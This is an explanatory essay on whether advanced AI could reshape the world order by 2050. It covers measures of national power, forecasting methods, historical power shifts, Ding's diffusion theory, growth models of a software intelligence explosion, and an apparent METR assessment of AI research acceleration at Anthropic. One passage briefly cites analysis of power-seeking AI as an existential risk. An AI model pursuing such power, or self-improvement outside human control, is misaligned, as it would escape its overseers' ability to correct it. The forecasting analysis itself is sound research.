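# Could advanced AI change the world order within a generation? The arguments, the forecasts and their reliability

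## What the question asks: world order, advanced AI and a generation

World order is the distribution of power among states and other large actors, together with the rules and institutions that rest on it. Today's main institutions, such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), date from the 1940s, when the United States had by far the strongest economy. China's growth has since shifted the distribution of power considerably, but most of those institutions remain. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could shift power much further within a generation (about 25 years, from 2026 to about 2050). A few of them think a handful of years would be enough. Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, slowly enough for governments and rivals to adjust.

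Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use one word for several events, and that part is easier to clear up.

### Measuring power

The political scientist Joseph Nye defines power as the ability to influence what others do to get the outcome one wants. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) uses nuclear weapons to illustrate that strength doesn't always get a state what it wants, since they are incomparably destructive but do little beyond deterring other nuclear states. Influence is hard to measure, so most analysts measure the resources behind it: economic output, military strength and control of key technology.

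How countries rank by output depends on the prices used. At purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price in every country, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025, the United States 14.6%, the euro area 11.4% and India 8.2%. At market exchange rates, the United States ranks first and China second. IMF projections for 2026 put the world economy at $123.6 trillion and the United States at $31.8 trillion, or roughly 26%, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives China about $20.7 trillion, or roughly 17%. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to how many soldiers or home-built ships a country can pay for, while exchange rates matter more when it buys foreign chips or oil. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, objects to using gross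 output at all, because it doesn't subtract what a state must spend to police, protect and serve its own people. On that view, the usual figures make poor, populous countries, including China and India, look stronger than they are.

The United States leads more clearly in military spending. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it, puts the American share of the world total in 2025 at 33%, China's at 12% and Russia's at 6.6%. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. But American spending fell mainly because Washington cut its financial military aid to other countries, so a one-year change of that size is weak evidence about which country could defeat the other. SIPRI also converts at market exchange rates, which probably understates what China's budget can buy.

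The American lead is widest in AI itself. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. GPU clusters are the linked chips that train and run AI models. Companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is why the definition of world order should include "other large actors".

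How much would have to change for the order to count as upended? China already leads the United States in output at purchasing power parity, and the order did not collapse when it took that lead, so the bar should be higher than a change of first place. Any of the following by 2050, with AI as the main cause, would clear it:

- One state produces at least 40% of world output at purchasing power parity, about twice China's present share. To get there in 25 years, the American economy would have to grow almost six percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, and the Chinese economy about four.
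- One state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In practice it would have to be able to disable the other nuclear powers' forces without serious fear of retaliation.
- A company can refuse its own government on a matter of national security, and the government has no means left to compel it.

The 40% figure is arbitrary, and 35% or 50% would be as easy to defend, but a fixed figure makes it possible to tell later who was right. The company threshold seems some way off, judging by a dispute Segal describes in which the state was still able to punish a company it depended on. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even while its model Claude was supporting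 American operations in Iran.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted under human direction, uses a definition close to OpenAI's, which requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These differences matter because a change of wording can move the median date in an expert survey by decades.

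Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI whose impact on society is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. An AGI that its developer kept locked in a data centre might therefore change very little, while a system well short of AGI could be transformative if it were very good at, say, designing weapons or running factories.

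Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people and firms use it widely in their products and routines. Finally, society changes measurably, in productivity, jobs, security or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The lag may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help people adopt it. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

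Estimates depend heavily on which stage of AI is being forecast, as one famously low estimate shows. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. Their event requires AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, below $25 an hour, with cheap robots for physical work and enough chips and power to run it at scale. They expected "stunning advancements" short of that, and said that even clearly superhuman AI would not qualify if it were expensive. A government worried about its rivals would still care about expensive superhuman AI.

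### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer alone or in teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues, the evaluation group METR estimated that a leading model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. The same report shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many disciplines, rising from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The best models were outscoring PhD-level experts on hard science questions by 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI also helps to build AI, and OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as instrumental in its own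 creation. But abilities have been uneven. On a set of tests adapted from human psychometrics, which Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-5 scored 57% relative to a well-educated adult, with critical gaps in areas such as long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures understate what AI can do now.

### Probabilities, medians and conditions

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of existing by 2030, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 75% chance by 2050. These are probabilities, and no single outcome can show that any of them was wrong; that takes a record of many forecasts. The forecaster's median is 2038, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. It is easy to misread this as a prediction that AGI will come in 2038. The same forecaster thinks there is one chance in five that it comes by 2030 and one in four that it does not come by 2050. (The median of a survey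 is the middle answer, with half the respondents earlier and half later.)

Now suppose the forecaster adds that, if AGI exists by 2038, there is a 30% chance that one state passes 40% of world output by 2050. This is a conditional forecast. The overall probability also depends on the chance if AGI has not arrived by 2038. If that chance is only 2%, the total is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%. A headline that quoted the 30% without the condition would nearly double the forecaster's overall estimate. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless want more forecasts in conditional form, because a government can learn little from an unconditional 20% about whether any policy would change the odds.

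### The chain of links

The usual case for upheaval is a chain of five events:

- A: AI reaches AGI, or something close to it, well before 2050.
- B: AI then does much of the research, and technical progress accelerates.
- C: Economic growth accelerates too, at the extreme to about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate for the world.
- D: The gains go disproportionately to a few states or companies.
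- E: The leaders turn their lead into political or military power before others catch up.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for the early links. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's total cognitive labour rivals that of humans, the combined effort must grow far faster. The paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, followed by rapid industrial expansion, although fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would lag.

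Human institutions would also lag, which bears on E. By the paper's calculation, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the last century had run at ten times its actual speed. Laws, alliances and arms programmes mostly move at the old pace, so a lead of a year or two could matter more than it ever has. Segal adds that the gap between leaders and followers will widen if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and capital and also begin to improve themselves. If either condition fails, followers have a better chance of catching up by imitation.

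Written as probabilities, the chain is

$$P(\text{upheaval by this route}) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)\,P(D \mid A,B,C)\,P(E \mid A,B,C,D)$$

where the bar means "given that". With 60% for every link, the product is about 8%. With 80% it is 33%, and with 90% it is 59%. Few people could defend the difference between 80% and 90% for events like these, and yet it decides whether upheaval is more likely than not.

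The formula is a rule of probability and holds for any five events. The main mistake people make when filling it in is treating the links as independent. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that AI greatly accelerates research by 2050, mostly because AGI may not arrive at all. But B has to be judged on the assumption that AGI already exists, and the same person might then say 80%. Putting 30% into the formula would count the doubt about AGI twice.

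Donald Trump's first nomination is the standard example of how multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can mislead. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts how the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015, gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who passes four stages has probably been stronger all along than the forecaster assumed. Similarly, if an AI proved able to run its own research, that would be a reason to raise the estimates for later stages.

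Dependence can also lower the combined probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiplied ten conditional probabilities to reach their 0.4% estimate, assigned a higher risk of war to a world approaching transformative AGI, since a state that expects to lose its export markets and military standing may attack. The same applies to E, because rivals who see one country booming can copy, steal, sabotage or form alliances while there is still time.

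Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same method to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI. It suggests the likely cause is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the result. It also treats its own estimate as a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

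A military or cyber advantage could make C unnecessary. A state whose AI could break into its rivals' networks at will, or find their hidden submarines, would not have to wait for its economy to grow. It might not even need full AGI, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, dangerous capabilities in fields such as hacking may come first. Suppose this shortcut has a 7% chance of succeeding and the five-link chain has an 8% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then between 8%, if the shortcut works only when the chain does too, and 15%, if the two never succeed together.

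There is also a slow route that doesn't require B. If AI spreads over two to four decades, as electricity did in American factories, a country that adopts it unusually well could substantially increase its share of world output by 2050 without any acceleration of research. To reach 40% that way, though, it would have to maintain a growth lead of four to six percentage points a year for 25 years while its competitors bought or copied much the same technology.

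## How quickly past technologies changed which states were powerful

Even in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, Britain didn't have a growth lead of four to six percentage points a year over the rest of the world. China has had one since 1990, but it was catching up from far behind, which is easier. But military power has sometimes shifted between states while their shares of output hardly changed.

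### Britain and China, 1750 to 1900

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much of the world's manufacturing each country did. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the shares, in percent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
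| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In 1800 Britain still manufactured only about an eighth as much as China, so most of its catching up took place over the next six decades. It drew level in about 1860, 110 years after the date of the first estimate, and by 1900 it manufactured three times as much as China.

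The table also gives the difference in growth rates. Dividing one country's share by another's cancels the world total, so the ratio of their shares is also the ratio of their outputs. Between 1750 and 1900 the ratio of British to Chinese output rose about 51-fold, which works out per year as

$$\left(\frac{18.5/6.2}{1.9/32.8}\right)^{1/150} \approx 1.027$$

So British manufacturing grew about 2.7% a year faster than Chinese manufacturing on average, and about 3.5% a year faster between 1800 and 1860. Neither gap would look remarkable in a single year, but over 25 years a 3.5% gap multiplies relative output by about 2.4.

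British growth was only part of the reason. On Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 10 in 1750 to 115 in 1913, while China fell from 8 to 3. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which prints the index, calls the data far from perfect, and the early Chinese figures are probably the least reliable. But the growth gap doesn't depend much on them. If China made a third less in 1750 than Bairoch thought, the average gap falls from 2.7% to 2.4%.

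The United States overtook Britain much faster than Britain had overtaken China. US manufacturing output rose from 64% of Britain's in 1880 to 128% in 1900. But in both cases the overtaking country grew about 3.5% a year faster than its rival, and the United States took under 20 years only because it started close to Britain. When a country takes first place from a near-equal, that is therefore weak evidence of a dramatic change in growth.

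It was also slow to affect the world order. Britain still had the largest navy and the leading international currency in 1914, and today's American-led institutions came only after two world wars. China, by contrast, lost the Opium War of 1839–42 and ceded Hong Kong while, on Bairoch's figures, it still manufactured more than Britain. Britain's steam-powered gunboats and better artillery mattered more than China's larger output of goods such as cloth and porcelain.

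### Faster cases

Meiji Japan is a clearer example of military power growing faster than output. The government that took over in 1868 introduced conscription, hired foreign instructors and bought modern warships. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Its share of world manufacturing was 2.4% in both 1880 and 1900, when Russia's was 8.8%. All four Japanese battleships at Tsushima, the decisive naval battle of the war with Russia, came from British yards. Japan was somewhat lucky in its opponents (Russia had to supply its army along a single-track railway across Siberia), but it still became a great power in little more than a generation, largely by buying and copying what others had invented.

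China's economic rise since 1990 is the fastest by any large country. At purchasing power parity, its share of world output was roughly 4% in 1990, about 16% in 2015 and 19.6% in 2025. Over those 35 years its economy grew about five percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. It could grow this fast because it started poor and could import machinery and methods that richer countries had spent a century developing. That source of growth runs out as a country nears the technological frontier, so China's record is weak evidence of how fast a leading country can extend its lead.

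The Soviet Union collapsed even faster. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet state no longer existed. This ended a distribution of power that had lasted since the 1940s. Russia kept the nuclear weapons but only about half of the Soviet population, and its economy shrank by roughly 40% during the 1990s. Technology was at most an indirect cause of the collapse. The Soviet economy had lagged in computing and much else for decades, but the immediate causes were political.

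The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It's the closest any state in modern history has come to holding a weapon that no rival could match, but it changed less than one might expect. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first. The monopoly didn't stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began the same year. A few prominent people wanted Washington to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb of its own, but Washington did neither. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

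The Pardee Institute at the University of Denver has built an index of national power that covers 188 countries and goes back to 1816. According to ISS African Futures' *Global Power Shifts*, which uses the index, national power rarely rises or falls abruptly unless a government collapses or some other catastrophe strikes. The Soviet case fits that finding well. But the result partly reflects how the index is built, because many of its components accumulate over decades, such as a working-age population living above the poverty line. The index would be slow to register a new kind of advantage.

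### Power transition theory

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, addresses whether such shifts lead to war. Organski argued that war is more likely when rival groups of states have roughly equal capabilities, and that peace is safest when the dissatisfied states are much weaker than the satisfied ones. He expected the aggressor to be one of a few strong but dissatisfied countries, and more often the weaker side. Organski predicted China's rise in the same book, as *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) points out, but he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. The United States overtook Britain without fighting it, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. Supporters reply that the Americans were broadly satisfied with the order Britain had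 built. That may be true, but a country's satisfaction is hard to measure before it is clear whether war will break out.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

Organski's theory is about what happens when countries grow at different rates. There is a separate dispute about why technology makes some of them grow faster, which matters for AI because the two main answers imply very different speeds of change.

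In the older "leading sectors" theory, power goes to the country that pioneers a new industry and dominates it while profits are high. The historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularise the theory, according to a book review published by the IMF (2024). Its supporters talk about races because they see the early years of a technology as decisive.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely across its economy, which need not be the one that invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Spreading one takes decades, because firms have to reorganise and large numbers of ordinary engineers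 have to learn the new methods.

Ding starts with Britain between about 1780 and 1840. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that productivity and industrial output took off only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding concludes that cotton and iron alone can't explain how Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. He gives more weight to the spread of machinery through many trades, and to the mechanics and engineers who knew how to use it. Some of them learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

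In the decades before the First World War, Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms applied basic chemical processes in more industries and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through the rest of manufacturing. The United States ended up with the productivity lead.

Japan in the 1980s is the most informative of Ding's cases because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and excelled in semiconductors, so on the leading-sectors view Japan should have overtaken the United States. In an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (2024), Ding says Japan started at about 30% of American productivity and at one point came within 5% of it. Japan's challenge then faded. Ding argues that this happened because the United States had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, so American firms used computers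 across the whole economy, including services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable of four reviews with a reply from Ding. The reviewers mostly agree with Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they disagree about how much he has explained.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was simply too small. He puts its population at about a third of America's. It was about half in 1990, but his objection still holds, because even with equal productivity Japan's economy would have been only half the size. Ding replies that he is comparing productivity as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. These two figures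 can't be in the same prices. With half the people, 85% per person comes to only about 43% of American output, and the 71% reflects an exceptionally strong yen at the time. So Kang seems right that Japan was never close to replacing the United States as the largest economy. Ding's account may still explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, though Kang offers another explanation, that Japan's governments avoided painful reforms. Japan's economy grew by 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3% a year, it would have ended up nearly twice as large.

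Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen worry that the theory is too easy to fit to the past, because one can always find some institution that helped a successful country spread the technology, and Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions work. He concedes this, and says their function stays constant, from mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. In his book, he also tests the idea on a wider sample of countries by comparing software engineering skills with the spread of computers, which makes it less dependent on a few hand-picked cases. But this test can't establish that the same process decides which great power becomes dominant, because there have been so few contests for dominance.

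Daniel Drezner raises the related objection that nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can partly predict this by counting how many patent classes use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is now much weaker for AI, because both those who expect fast change and those who expect slow change treat AI as general-purpose.

A more serious limit is that, as Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee, his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Gunboats on Chinese rivers and the atomic bomb, for example, affected security through military force. The historical evidence for slow change is therefore much better for economic power than for military power.

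### What would have to be different about AI

To reach 40% of the world economy within a generation, a leading economy would have to grow as fast as one that is catching up. Between 1800 and 1860, British manufacturing grew about 2.9% a year faster than the rest of the world's. This overstates the advantage of Britain's whole economy, because its farming and services grew more slowly than its factories. If total output grew faster than the rest of the world's by that same 2.9% a year, China would need about 35 years to reach 40%, and the United States about 48. With the growth advantage that China has had since 1990, the times fall to about 20 and 27 years. But China could copy other countries' technology, while a leader would need AI to keep producing new technology about as fast as China could import it.

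Adoption would also have to be much quicker. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding says he has confirmed the long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies, including their military uses. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons. He suggests that AI might start to affect national power ten or more years from now.

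The AI company Anthropic expects a far faster change. Its paper *2028* (2026) predicts that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, and that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". The company was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had a reason to stress urgency. Its evidence for "weeks" is also thin. According to ChinAI, it rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where weapons are now developed and tested in weeks. A peacetime army won't tolerate the failures and disruption that a country fighting for survival will accept.

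There is still a good reason to think AI might spread faster than electricity did. The delays Ding describes come largely from the time it takes to train people, and AI can supply some of the skill. A factory owner in 1900 had to find an engineer who understood electric motors, but an AI system that can do the engineer's work can run at thousands of firms as soon as there are enough chips. Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI a special case, and Ding allows that it could be one if AI systems start to improve themselves. He doubts that this would remove the need to reorganise, citing a three-person team at OpenAI that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and its members had to redefine their jobs. One small team's experience with models that have since been surpassed is weak evidence about a whole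 economy. But firms also have to change contracts, buildings and supply chains, and better models won't necessarily speed all of that up.

The leader would also have to stay ahead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that this lead would grow, because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods and models. The American nuclear monopoly lasted at least twice as long and did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. For a shorter lead in AI to achieve more, either research would have to make decades of progress in two years, or the leader would have to use its advantage in a way the United States chose not to in the 1940s.

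Some large changes would have precedents. Within 25 years, a big country has quadrupled its share of world output, one of two superpowers has disappeared, and one leading industrial country has overtaken another. Even Ding's "ten years or later" allows for AI to have large effects on power before 2050. An economy with 40% of world output would be much more unusual. The nearest modern precedent is the United States in 1945, which by common estimates made about half of the world's manufactured goods, largely because the war had wrecked its competitors.

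## How AI could speed up AI research

A short lead in AI would matter much more if research moved far faster than it has so far. The argument that it will depends on AI doing the research itself. Each improvement in AI would then help produce the next, and progress could keep accelerating for a while without many more people or chips. At least one company seems to have sped up since late 2025, probably because of AI, but it's much less clear whether the acceleration will compound.

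### The feedback loop

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power (compute) and find better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Together, these amount to more than a tenfold improvement a year. Work done after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three, though that estimate is informal. All these estimates date from early 2025.

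Until recently, people found nearly all the better algorithms. The loop begins when AI takes over that work:

1. AI systems think of ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and interpret the results.
2. Some of the ideas work, and the company gets better algorithms.
3. With better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies of the AI researcher, and each copy is more capable.
4. The larger and better workforce finds the next improvements sooner.

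AI systems could improve AI software, and the better software could then speed up further improvements. No step in this loop needs new chips, which is why people call the extreme version a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the loop could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. It would then be much faster than any process that has to wait for chip factories and power stations. But it could stop because the easy improvements are found first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

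### When progress accelerates

A standard equation from the economics of growth describes the contest between a growing workforce and harder problems. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research going on. Then the growth rate of A is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 0.6, twice as much research makes progress about 50% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given amount of research produces by about 30%.

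While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good gives twice as much research labour on the same chips. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

So growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1.

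If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, software becomes a thousand times better in about 22 months. The equation makes A infinite after 45 months, which is impossible, so growth must eventually run into the limits of what a chip can do.

If λ stays at 0.6 and β rises to 0.86, r falls to 0.7 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes three months, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years.

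Automation can still make a large difference when r is below 1. Suppose a company's software had been tripling in efficiency each year, and full automation makes progress eight times as fast at first. If r is 0.7, progress then slows, but takes about three years to return to its old rate. In those three years, the company makes about seven years' worth of software progress. That would give it a large lead over a rival without such AI, even without an explosion.

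### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can also use the equation to estimate r from past data. If software has improved at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency tripled every year, r would be 1.2 with research input growing 2.5-fold a year, but only 0.8 with input growing fourfold. Nobody has good figures for research input, which includes staff, their skill and the chips they use for experiments.

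Researchers at Epoch AI applied this approach to particular kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, though the computer vision estimate had very wide error bars. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, took 1.2 as their central value for AI research and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. They drew heavily on Epoch AI's figures, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Because the range is so wide and the threshold is well inside it, there is little reason to be confident either that progress would accelerate explosively or that it would fizzle out.

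Past gains from algorithms may also overstate the gains to expect in a software explosion, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson cites mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each input. With invented numbers, it might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. In the past, companies kept increasing the size of their runs, so they got the larger benefit and credited it to the algorithm. In a software explosion, training compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would help less.

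Davidson accepts that this lowers r but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with the one before, and compute grows only about threefold between them. In another invented example, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.3 times in a year, and holding compute fixed gives 2.5. This correction reduces the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would take r from 1.2 to 0.9. Even a modest bias matters because the best guess for r is so close to the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures that would show how large the bias is.

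### Whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips

The main objection to the loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. An AI workforce might double in a few months, but the number of chips can't grow that fast, so the company could end up with far more good ideas than it can test.

Suppose research input depends on both labour, L, and compute for experiments, C:

$$R = L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

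Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested roughly these weights. With them, ten times the labour and the same compute give only 3.5 times the research input. If compute (C) is fixed and labour (L) grows in proportion to A, the case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 no longer explodes. Each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last, whereas before it took 7% less time. An explosion would require r to exceed 1.8.

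Those who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes in setting them up, and stop unpromising ones early. In addition, the calculation above counts only the number of AI researchers, but better algorithms also make each of them more capable. If effective labour grew with the square of A, progress would again be explosive, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the last.

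The first of these replies is weaker than it looks because it depends on small experiments being informative. If the best algorithms only outperform others in large runs, researchers will have to keep testing at large scale. The point about capability is stronger, though nobody has measured how much a more capable AI researcher adds when it has to share the same chips.

How much AI could speed up AI research depends heavily on how far labour can replace compute. The formula above assumes that more labour always helps somewhat, however few chips there are. At the other extreme, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers add nothing once every chip is busy. The truth is probably between the two, and it may be closer to the second extreme when AI labour has grown a thousandfold than when it has grown tenfold.

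Kwa has some evidence on whether the parts of research other than coding are a bottleneck, though it reveals little about whether chips are one. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half (thinking, planning, reading results) had been a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled before more code became pointless. Kwa concludes that AI coding tools alone had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. However, AI writes longer code. In a trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much when they were allowed to use it. Some of the extra code at Anthropic is probably barely useful too. Even so, an eightfold rise is hard to explain if coding and the rest of research are useful only in fixed proportions.

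Training time could be another bottleneck. Eth and Davidson note that it takes months to train a model from scratch, which would limit how often the loop can repeat. They find possible workarounds for this and for the cost of experiments. One option for training time is to keep improving an existing model and train a new one only occasionally.

Anthropic's chief science officer has since published evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. On the same day, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed more. This supports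 the idea that software can advance a long way without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements can both be true if researchers need most of their chips for experiments rather than final training runs, in which case the objection about compute still holds, but for experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

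The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

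METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the acceleration is more certain than its size. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

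The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR pools models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic started behind its competitors and then passed them, which would make its growth faster than that of the field as a whole. The Anthropic-only estimate matters more for the balance of power between companies, but 1.4 may be a better guide to how fast the best available AI is improving.

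Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the pace of AI progress has changed if one includes the models that Anthropic uses internally. Outsiders could easily have missed this, because with public models alone one can argue that the only change was a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's models have kept improving since METR's staff left. 机器之心 reports, from Kaplan's charts, that an unreleased model from November scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

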